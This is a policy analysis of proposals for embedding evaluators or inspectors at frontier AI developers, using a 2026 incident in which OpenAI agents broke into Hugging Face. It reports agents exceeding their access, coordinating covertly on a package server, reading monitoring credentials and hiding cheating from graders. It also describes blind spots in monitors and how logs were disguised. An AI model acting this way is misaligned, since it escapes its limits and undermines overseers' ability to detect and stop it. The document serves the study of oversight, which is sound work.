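The assessors have much more than API access. They can see unreleased models, and some can examine training data and monitoring records. If Apollo's six people work full-time for the four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, probably more than twice the total for all the earlier projects at both companies.

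This access is also much less than an employee gets. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to bring OpenAI in before the conversation gets serious, so an employee worried about her manager is unlikely to raise it that way.

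Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

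Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's pledge. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support them on access. OpenAI's announcement cited the White House accord, and thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. The company answered that embedded assessments still have no agreed standards, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

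None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi also points out. OpenAI has given outsiders an unusually close look at some of its models, but it has not yet asked any of the four assessors to check this. Amodei had called embedded evaluators key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, which is also what an ordinary scheduled audit checks.

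## Proposals for permanent inspectors at AI developers, and the powers the law now gives

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided how much outsiders could see inside their companies. Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements, most of which would place private evaluators or government inspectors at developers permanently. The law provides for much less. The US state laws that are furthest along rely on audits and reports written by developers. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators strong powers to demand information, but it doesn't station anyone at a developer.

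### What GovAI recommends

Charnock and colleagues have the most detailed plan, which divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms bind the two sides, what they publish, and who hears about a serious problem. They offer their answers as a starting point that developers could adopt now, without a new law.

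They want evaluators to cover at least the monitoring of AI agents that work inside the company, the limits on what those agents can access, and the alignment of the company's models, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intended. The monitoring needs checking because high overall coverage can still miss the most dangerous work. OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

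Less is known about how embedded assessment would work in the other two areas. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried it for the limits on agents. For alignment, they suggest testing copies of a model saved at different points in its training, because a bad tendency can appear partway through and be hidden by the end. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model remarked that it might be under test rose from 2% to more than 20%, a change that tests of the finished model alone would not show.

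Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They could test live systems, question staff, and read internal messages and incident reports. The developer would grant further requests by default, and would have to give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. This is much more access than OpenAI gave its four assessors in November.

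### Continuous presence and surprise

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments. Developers keep changing their models, the tools those models can use and the systems that monitor them, so a finding can be out of date within weeks. During METR's pilot, for example, Anthropic fixed one monitoring fault in under 24 hours. A permanent team can also start investigating an incident without first negotiating a contract.

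Both sides can plan for a visit of fixed length, but the evaluators may run out of time or drop an unexpected lead to meet the deadline. Charnock and colleagues prefer visits that end when the evaluators have answered an agreed set of questions. They would accept regular visits of this kind, with extra ones after serious incidents, only until continuous assessment is possible.

The argument from speed works well for monitoring software but less well for subjects that change more slowly, such as how the board handles warnings. Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic reviews may be enough where little changes, though they expect such cases to be uncommon. They have no measurements of how much more a permanent team would find.

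They discuss random spot checks as an option but leave them out of their starting recommendations. Such checks could show evaluators the company on an ordinary day and encourage good practice all year. But a developer might have to find staff at short notice, or even pause a large training run, and might refuse to take part if unannounced checks were a condition.

Leaving out unannounced inspections should matter little if an evaluator already has a desk and a login and can open any record without booking a visit, as long as the people she is checking can't see what she is looking at. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers supervise evaluators, log their activity and compare it with the approved scope of the assessment. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but a team could also learn from them that its records are next. The NRC's rules forbid staff to announce an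 inspector's presence, and Charnock and colleagues propose nothing similar. A developer could get most of the security benefit by sending the logs to a security team that has no contact with the staff under assessment.

### Quarterly reports and the route upwards

Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, covering what they examined, what they found, the evidence for it, and which recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked. The evaluators would control the text and state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, with a timetable for the changes it accepted and reasons for rejecting the others.

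If evaluators found a problem on a random day, the next quarterly report would be about six weeks away on average, compared with six months for an annual one. The developer would hear about the problem much sooner, because evaluators would share their findings privately before publication.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block a report while still disclosing that the assessment took place. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress the reports the public most needs, and Charnock and colleagues want guarantees against such suppression.

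Under the plan, findings would first go to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved problems would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. METR's pilot at Anthropic seems to have had no formal procedure for escalating serious problems.

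Reporting to government is the last step. Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their starting recommendations but treat it as a high-priority extension for cases that the company's own bodies have failed to resolve. The evaluators would send a largely unredacted report to an agency named in advance. Charnock and colleagues concede that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary, because the prospect of such a report could deter developers from taking part.

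Charnock and colleagues leave open what should trigger a move from each step of the escalation ladder to the next. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank also had people above them with more power, but their draft enforcement agreement was still unfinished when the bank failed. A deadline might help. For example, a serious fault that a developer had not fixed within 30 days would go to the board automatically, without an argument about whether it was serious enough to escalate.

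### The costs GovAI concedes

Developers worry most about trade secrets. An evaluator in the building may overhear conversations unrelated to her work, and employees may tell her more in the corridor than they would in writing. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. American law already makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

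Developers that invite evaluators also take on legal risk. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. An evaluator's report could likewise be used as evidence against the AI developer that invited the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues point out that this would hurt developers that volunteer and protect those that refuse. That is a good argument for requiring every frontier developer to take part, though they don't recommend it.

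Evaluators are scarce, so posting them inside companies takes them away from other work, such as testing models before release. Computing costs can be high too. METR and Redwood's six-day investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of AI services for analysis.

Long contact with a developer can weaken an evaluator's independence. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators, declaring conflicts of interest and having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Rotation needs spare evaluators, which the field doesn't have, so outside review is probably the more practical safeguard for now. Charnock et al. believe the benefits of embedding evaluators substantially outweigh the drawbacks. They can't quantify either, so this is a judgement, and developers with more secrets to lose may disagree.

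### Government supervisors

Others would give the job to the state. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that regulators might need powers to request information, investigate on site and require audits. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues suggested in a single sentence that it "might even make sense" to locate some regulators permanently in developers' offices.

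That sentence follows from their view that governments should begin with broad principles, such as keeping risks acceptably low, because detailed rules would soon be out of date. A regulator can often check compliance with a detailed rule from documents, but to judge whether a company has kept risks acceptably low, she needs to understand how the company works and have the discretion to correct it. They assume that regulators are better at judging a developer's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that if this is wrong, more specific rules might be preferable. The case for such close oversight would then be weaker.

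*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* summarises Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), on how such a regulator could work. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Public servants could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings, as bank supervisors do.

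Wills would have supervisors begin gently, by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license. These powers directly address the main weakness of the 2026 arrangements, under which evaluators could not enter uninvited or force a developer to fix a problem.

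Wills lists several risks of giving supervisors discretion. They might act arbitrarily, obstruct useful work or leave companies unsure how to comply. They might also defer to companies that could offer them much higher salaries. Their access to secrets would make them a target for hackers. He thinks careful design and hiring can manage these risks, but the banking record shows how hard it is to get supervisors to use their discretion in time.

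Charnock and colleagues treat both Wills's paper and *Supervising Risk* by Werbach and Conti-Brown (2026) as arguments for borrowing from industries with on-site reviews. They note that neither paper sets out what embedded assessments at an AI developer should involve in practice.

In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Bennett builds on Wills but thinks the image of a resident nuclear inspector is somewhat misleading, and finds banking a more useful comparison. He wants supervisors to have extensive rights to information, monitor each company continuously and learn it in depth. An office in the company's building is only one possible part of this. The evidence from banks fits his view, since it supports close and frequent supervision much more strongly than stationing supervisors on site permanently.

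*Who Can Say No?* (2026) considers how a supervisor might misuse the power to stop work or fail to use it. It calls for rules on what evidence a stop requires and how long it can last. The supervisor could order a short emergency stop, but only an independent body could extend it, and the developer would have the right to a fast appeal. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and have to wait before taking a job at the company.

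It also calls for recording and reviewing the supervisor's decisions not to act. This is the most useful idea in the proposal, because inaction usually goes unrecorded. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors could postpone a downgrade without anyone having to justify the delay at the time. Every limit on the supervisor's access would also be published, so that exceptions could not accumulate unnoticed.

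### Private evaluators with official backing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would leave the work to private auditors and focuses on how much an audit can prove. It defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At the top level, they can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

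Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. If they are right, even a permanent inspector with broad access could not yet rule out deception by a determined company. Better tools for checking what a company has done with its computers and models may therefore matter as much as more time on site.

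Their auditors would not necessarily stay permanently. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for changes in between. A conclusion would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind it stopped being true. Boards and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

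To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation, limits on shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a nonprofit body with government-approved standards that could disqualify auditors. Several of the 48 authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits. This is a reason for some caution about the paper's call for more auditing, but less about its claim that the strongest audits aren't possible yet, which doesn't help evaluators sell anything.

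In a 2026 essay, Leicht argues that the American government should secure permanent access to AI developers for private evaluators. A few evaluators would work at each company, read its internal messages and logs, and ask to speak to executives. They would investigate incidents and could contact government agencies directly.

Leicht has four reasons for not using government staff. The government lacks the expertise. Its departments are fighting over who will control AI policy, and expertise built up in one of them could be wasted if another won. AI researchers already know and talk to the private evaluators. And he thinks putting officials inside companies would be too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's practice.

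Leicht concedes that the third reason is also the usual argument about capture. He expects a government mandate to help, because evaluators who no longer need an invitation can annoy developers without losing access. A mandate could plausibly relieve the particular pressure METR and Redwood described after the Hugging Face investigation, but it would do less about friendships between evaluators and developers' staff. Leicht accepts that the government would have to oversee the evaluators too.

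Leicht's evaluators could not order a developer to do anything. Officials would decide whether to act. Because Leicht doubts that Congress would pass a law in time, he is willing to start with a phone call from the White House. He thinks companies would comply, since some are preparing to sell shares to the public and others want good relations with the administration. He admits that this isn't quite constitutional and that he would prefer legislation. This approach could work quickly when officials are worried, but if the White House had no interest in a finding, the evaluators would have nowhere else to take it.

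### American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies

The most intrusive proposal comes from a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). It addresses a different problem, which is how the United States and China could each verify that the other was slowing down AI development if they agreed to do so. Technical tools that could prove this without exposing secrets are not yet reliable, so the commentary proposes sending people to check.

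Under "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work at frontier AI companies in both countries. They would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and data on computer use, and could question employees and inspect the hardware. They might use AI systems to search the records for violations. This would let them check compliance with detailed limits, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own. Governments would look for secret projects separately, by tracing chip sales and checking satellite images and electricity use.

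The obvious objection is that each country would hand its companies' secrets to its main rival. The commentary answers that AI companies leak so much, and are so easy for a state to spy on, that inspection would change little. That seems too strong, because a spy gets pieces of information at some risk and may misunderstand them, while an inspector could read the whole record at leisure and ask an engineer to explain it. Two governments might still accept losing those secrets if they feared an arms race more.

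The plan also relies heavily on company records. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation, mostly because of technical accidents. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed, agents had used techniques that could make the recorded commands differ from what they did. OpenAI had invited that investigation, and a government that wanted to cheat could presumably distort the records more. Hiding a data center would be much harder than hiding a log entry, though.

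### The proposals side by side

A dash marks a point on which the named work makes no specific recommendation.

| Proposal | Who employs the inspector | What they may see | How long they stay, and whether they can surprise | What they publish | Who acts on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Independent evaluation organisation | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with internal risk assessors | Continuously; spot checks discussed but not recommended as a start | Detailed report at least quarterly | Senior employee, then the board; government as a later extension |
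| Schuett and colleagues | Government, alongside independent third parties | Information the regulator needs, through reporting duties and investigative powers | Some regulators perhaps permanently | – | Regulator with power to correct practices |
| Wills | Government | Internal documents, staff and meetings | Ongoing supervision | – | Supervisor, who can delay a release or revoke a license |
| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditor | Depends on the assurance level; includes models, records and staff | Reviews at intervals and after major events, with automated monitoring | Summary or redacted report | Board and executives; regulators in some cases |
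| Leicht | Private evaluator with government backing | Messages, logs and executives | Permanently | – | The executive branch, if it chooses |
| AI Frontiers | The American and Chinese governments | Nearly everything, read-only | On site for as long as the agreement lasts | – | The two governments |

The proposals all call for giving outsiders much deeper access than they have had, and they mostly favor continuous contact over surprise visits. They differ most in what they need to take effect, shown in the last column. Charnock and colleagues' proposal could start immediately because it needs only a developer's agreement, but the developer could later withdraw it. Wills's supervisor could overrule a developer, but only after a legislature had created the office. Leicht tries to avoid that delay by relying on an administration that can pressure companies without a new law.

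### What the law allows

European regulators come closest to having Wills's powers, but they lack his constant contact with the company. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

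The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches that include refusing access. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Its enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. But a request for access must state its purpose and set a deadline, so the developer gets notice. Article 92 does not give the Commission a right to enter a developer's offices or to stay in them.

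Article 75 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, indirectly allows some unannounced inspections. It gives the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over an AI system when the same company makes both the system and the model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under the EU's general product-safety rules, those powers include entering business premises and inspecting them unannounced. But the powers exist to check whether a product meets its legal obligations, so they probably wouldn't let inspectors examine agents that a company uses only for its own research. They also don't provide for a permanent presence.

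The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The code doesn't place these evaluators permanently inside the company.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, from 2028, to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the section of the law that contains the framework requirement. The auditor has access because the developer hired her, much as in Gujarat before the reform there. The audit requirement does not give state officials a right of entry, or auditors a right to arrive unannounced or stay between audits.

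An annual audit is a poor way to catch a fault in software that changes every week, but it is still worth having because it could establish whether a developer has followed its own published rules. None of OpenAI's four assessors has been asked to check this.

California already requires more frequent reports under SB 53, a law passed in 2025. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, frontier developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. That is about as often as GovAI recommends, but the developer writes the summary and no one checks it on site. An embedded evaluator's quarterly report could provide that check.

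The 2025 version of SB 813, another California measure, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to set standards and certify developers that chose to apply. Certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits. A certifier could have asked for extensive access, even unannounced visits, as a condition of certification, but only from developers that wanted the certificate. The bill gave state inspectors no right to enter or stay. Supporters now usually call such private certifiers independent verification organisations, and Leicht describes California as having adopted that approach in 2026.

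The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required auditors to register with a California state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. That could help with the independence problem, since a lenient auditor would have something to lose. The bill would not require developers to admit auditors, with or without notice, or to keep them on site.

The FRONTIER Act is a federal bill, and unless Congress passes it, nobody gains a right under it to enter a developer's premises, arrive unannounced or stay there continuously. Leicht thinks much of its language could form the basis of a law, including its concept of an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. In his plan, an embedded evaluator who saw a developer approaching that point would have the phone number of an official able to intervene. He doubted that Congress would act in time, because midterm elections were approaching and a divided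 government was likely to follow.

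## Whether the case for resident inspection carries over to AI developers

No law yet puts an inspector permanently inside an AI developer, so anyone who wants one there has to argue for it. The argument has five premises:

1. Important failures at AI developers arise between scheduled audits and are brief or easy to hide.
2. A person working on site could recognise them.
3. A few such people can cover enough of a company that has thousands of staff and many AI agents and does its work in code.
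4. These people stay independent of the company.
5. Someone with power acts on what they report.

The argument works only if all five are true, so it can be doubtful even if each is fairly likely. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

### Brief failures with lasting causes

The best-documented failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The break-in lasted three days, and an annual audit would almost certainly have missed it. Anthropic's models also got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Charnock and colleagues note that this initially went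 undetected.

But the causes, like the missing fire door, lasted much longer than the break-in. OpenAI's monitors did not read the models' reasoning during cybersecurity tests, and many test environments shared one password for the internal server that supplied them with software packages. Nobody was hiding either fault, and an auditor who asked in April which tests the monitors covered could have found the monitoring gap.

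The main reply is that repairs at an AI developer go out of date quickly. OpenAI rebuilt the package server on 6 July and blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet. An audit that approved the repair on 6 July would have been wrong two days later. So the premise is right about the events and some of their causes, but a scheduled audit could still have caught the most important cause.

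Concealment is also different at AI developers, because models as well as staff may hide evidence. At the Indian drug plants, staff forged records before the inspectors came. At OpenAI, some models tried to erase or alter their own outputs so that the automatic grader would not notice they had cheated, though the company found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. An agent in a test presumably doesn't know when the auditor is due, so surprise visits do little to prevent this kind of concealment, though they still make sense against concealment by staff.

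### Recognising a fault without license conditions

A resident inspector at a reactor can check a broken pump against the plant's license, which may require a shutdown. AI developers have no such license. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's responders traced a security alert to agents using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. An outside evaluator who disagreed could have relied only on her own judgement.

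An inspector can recognise many faults without a license condition to judge them against. During METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, the evaluator found that changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different source, so the monitors would probably skip it. The monitors also missed every call made by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work. Both were faults by Anthropic's own standard, since it wanted the monitors to work. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the first fault "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The pilot is good evidence that an outsider with deep access can recognise technical weaknesses.

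Decisions like the one on 27 June are harder, but OpenAI has since written a rule for them that is close to a license condition. Its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they receive an alert and can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviors that staff must refer to more senior people, including unauthorized coordination between agents. An evaluator could check whether staff follow these rules, but they are weaker than a reactor license because OpenAI can change them, while a reactor operator can't rewrite its own license.

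Even clear requirements don't guarantee recognition, as the residents at Davis-Besse showed when they lived with the symptoms of a corroding reactor for years.

### Two residents, 1,200 agents

The NRC has at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Two residents work ten person-days in a five-day week, and if they divide their time as the first residents did, they spend about half of it inspecting.

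The nearest comparison at an AI developer is the investigation of the July break-in. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI over six days, or at most 18 person-days, studying events from a single week. That is more inspector time per calendar week than a reactor gets.

Relative to the amount of activity, it got far less. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200, or 400 per investigator, in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Charnock and colleagues report that the material came to roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. In 18 eight-hour days, the investigators could have spent less than seven minutes on each transcript if they ignored the board.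 To read the board instead, they would have had to read more than two entries a second.

AI systems did much of the reading. Spending the same $400,000 every week on one set of tests at one company would cost about $21 million a year, or about 30% of the funding commitments METR raised in the six months to August.

Matching the reactors' ratio of resident inspectors to staff would be more manageable. A developer with ten times a plant's staff would need 20 residents, and six developers of that size would need 120, fewer than the NRC's 150. But headcount is a poor measure of how much work a developer does when AI agents do so much of it.

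Reading random samples of transcripts is likely to reveal misbehavior only if it is common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a resident reads 20 randomly chosen transcripts a day. If one transcript in 100 shows forbidden behavior, she has a 63% chance of seeing at least one such transcript in a five-day week. If the rate is one in 100,000, her chance over a working year of 250 days is about 5%. The July agents were numerous, so a sample from the right tests might have found them quickly. A single agent quietly sabotaging its work would be much harder to find this way.

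A few people therefore can't watch the agents at an AI developer the way residents watch a control room, but they can test the software that monitors the agents, as METR's lone evaluator did at Anthropic. This is close to the NRC's original idea that its inspectors should check the operator's quality controls rather than try to check everything themselves. Testing the monitoring software makes the third premise plausible, but the residents would depend on the developer's monitors for nearly everything they did not test.

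### Whether logs can replace the inspector's desk

If software does most of the reading, the person who checks it might not need to be in the building. The best evidence for this is in OpenAI's own account, which says that the monitors it now runs would have caught the agents' first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time to stop the tests. But this is OpenAI's own claim, about an incident it had already studied closely. OpenAI tuned the monitors it used in its review to recognise this kind of behavior, and if that tuning also improved the monitors it now runs, they may do worse on the next incident.

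The records an evaluator sees can matter more than whether the evaluator works on site. In a METR study that Charnock and colleagues cite, monitors caught 80% of misbehavior on average when they could see an agent's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. A remote evaluator who can see the reasoning would probably do better than an on-site evaluator who can't.

A remote reader might not notice that logs are incomplete or misleading. The July transcripts had gaps, and agents may have disguised some of the commands in them. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if the investigators had a different set of records, but an outsider would need access to the underlying systems to find out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read 956 stored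 secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the records an evaluator relies on.

Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra model can do more than its predecessor without writing out its reasoning, and has more control over the reasoning it does write out.

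Logs also tend to leave out why people did things. The record of 27 June includes the advice to keep the test running, but an evaluator would want to ask the on-call staff what they thought the agents were doing and what would have changed their minds. She could ask by video call, but Charnock and colleagues expect such conversations to be easier in person, especially on sensitive subjects. That is reasonable, though nobody has compared the two.

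The stronger argument for having evaluators work on site is security. Charnock and colleagues consider deeper access to sensitive information the main benefit of embedding, and accept that evaluators could in theory have the same access as a remote employee. But remote access sends credentials over the internet, and someone who stole them might copy a model or remove its safeguards. On this view, working on site is largely a way to protect sensitive information, and it will matter less as secure remote access improves.

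Choosing a surprise date hardly matters when an evaluator can pull records at any time, because one query can cover every day for which the company has kept records. In the earlier invented example, four random visits a year had a 10.5% chance of catching a ten-day breach. Quarterly queries would catch it every time if the breach left a record, the company kept its records for at least three months, and the evaluator knew what to look for.

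A resident inspector needs to keep staff from predicting which records she will read, and she can't do that if the staff she is checking can see her queries. A rule that stops the developer from deleting or editing records would provide much of the protection that an unannounced arrival provides at a drug factory. A surprise test of a model would have to be one that the model can't tell apart from ordinary work.

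### Independence and who pays for it

Resident evaluators at AI developers would face the same pull to side with their hosts as resident bank examiners do. The developer can also decline to invite them back and may be paying them, pressures that government inspectors mostly avoid. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that an evaluator may hold shares in the company or come to rely on its regular contracts.

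Under one proposal, AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, it would pay an estimated $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period.

The Gujarat experiment gives this some support, though the reform there also included repeat measurements, which the fund alone would not provide. The fund would also depend on the companies' contributions, and unless a law required these, a company that disliked its evaluators could threaten to stop paying.

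The government mandate that Leicht wants would ease evaluators' fear of losing access but leave their social ties in place, and he calls the question of who should oversee the evaluators an open problem. This premise is currently weak, though much of the weakness comes from how evaluators are invited and paid, which would affect a remote evaluator just as much.

### A thought experiment: the July incident with inspectors present

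The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The inspectors are hypothetical. Each can see whatever an employee doing similar work could see, but none can give orders.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note on the package server asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an internal team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
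| 27 June, a Saturday | Responders trace an alert to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July, a weekend | The server fails; staff find that someone has gained administrator control of it and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
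| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents' part in the break-in |

The agents first gained access to the internet 46 days before the eve of the break-in. A week-long annual audit, scheduled independently of these events, would have had about a one in seven chance of overlapping with that period. Advance notice would have made little difference, since the staff were not hiding what the agents did. An audit would have had its best chance of helping earlier, by finding in the spring that the monitors did not cover cybersecurity tests. If OpenAI had then fixed that, it might have stopped the agents in May, even if the auditor had never heard of a message board.

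A random one-day visit would have had about a one in eight chance of falling within the 46 days. The visitor would also have had to ask about the package server, out of everything in the company. If she had found the board, she could have reported it, but she would have left before anyone decided what to do.

A resident inspector might have heard in late May what the internal team had seen. She could have read about the 27 June alert on the following Monday, much as a reactor's resident inspector reads the plant's problem reports. She could also have spoken up between 5 and 7 July, while OpenAI was repairing the server.

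The last of these was the best, because the leaders who handled the repair did not understand why the message board mattered. A resident who knew about both the May sighting and the June alert could have told them that agents had been cooperating and reaching the internet for six weeks. She would also have been asking to delay tests that had not yet restarted, which is easier to grant than a shutdown. By 8 July her chances were worse. She had three working days before the break-in, which began on a Friday evening in California and continued over the weekend, when a resident who worked office hours would have been at home.

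This favors the resident, but with two large reservations. First, it is obvious now which alert mattered, but a resident in June would have had to pick it out from all the others. Second, the warning lasted for weeks, and an evaluator who came for one day every month, even on a date that everyone knew, would have been there at least once during the 46 days. For most of the period before the break-in, regular short visits with good access to records would have offered some of the same opportunities as permanent presence. The exception is the three days after the agents got out again, when an automatic alarm would have been faster than either a resident or a visiting evaluator.

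### Who would have stopped the test

On 27 June, people at OpenAI had the information and the power to stop the test, and they let it continue. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank and the inspectors at Boar's Head likewise knew enough to demand changes well before each disaster. An evaluator adds little if she passes a warning to people who already have it and have decided it isn't serious.

Supporters of embedding can answer that under Leicht's plan she could take the warning to a government official instead. But if she had called one on 29 June to report that agents in a test were swapping notes on a package server, the official would probably have asked OpenAI whether it had the situation under control. OpenAI would probably have said yes and believed it, and few officials would have overruled the company on that evidence.

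OpenAI's 30-minute rule deals with this better because it makes pausing the default when an alert is unresolved, so the on-call staff would have needed a reason to continue. A company could apply the same idea to restarts by requiring an outside evaluator's agreement before it resumes any test in which agents have broken out of their restrictions. On 7 July, that would have given a resident real influence without giving her control over the rest of OpenAI's research. The company would have to accept the rule voluntarily, or a legislature would have to impose it.

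This premise is the least secure of the five. The other four can all hold and the evaluator can still watch a test restart.

### What presence would cost

On-site evaluators could overhear a developer's research plans, while remote access could make its models easier to steal. Which arrangement a developer prefers may depend on which risk worries it more.

False reassurance is harder to guard against. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the May sighting, the June alert and the early July repair, which matter most for judging how OpenAI handled the warnings. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes that the agreed scope also excluded how the behavior had arisen during training. A reader who heard only that independent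 experts had investigated could easily assume they had examined all of this. The risk would be greater with permanent evaluators, because people would expect someone there all year to have seen everything. Evaluators could reduce this risk by listing in each report the important things they did not examine.

The most serious practical drawback of resident inspection is that it would divert scarce experts from testing models before release. Leicht says METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job and that most other organisations are far from it.

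But testing before release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage in July, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. That is a good reason to move some experts inside, but a weaker reason to keep them there permanently. One evaluator found several faults at Anthropic in three weeks, and nobody knows how many more she would have found if she had stayed for months. While experts are this scarce, short visits to several companies may well achieve more than a long stay at one.

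### Whistleblowers, investigations and remote tests

Koivula and Tlaie call for a protected channel through which evaluators can report interference, and for penalties on companies that retaliate. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to preserve evaluators' rights to blow the whistle. Employees far outnumber any evaluators a company could host, and they already know the systems. Similar protection for them would help when someone knows of a problem and expects managers to ignore or punish the warning, as the researchers dismissed by OpenAI say happened to them.

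Whistleblower protection would probably have done less in May. A team saw the agents misbehave, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone silenced the team. The knowledge did not reach the people who needed it in July. Whistleblower protection and resident inspectors can also support each other, since NRC residents take safety complaints directly from plant employees.

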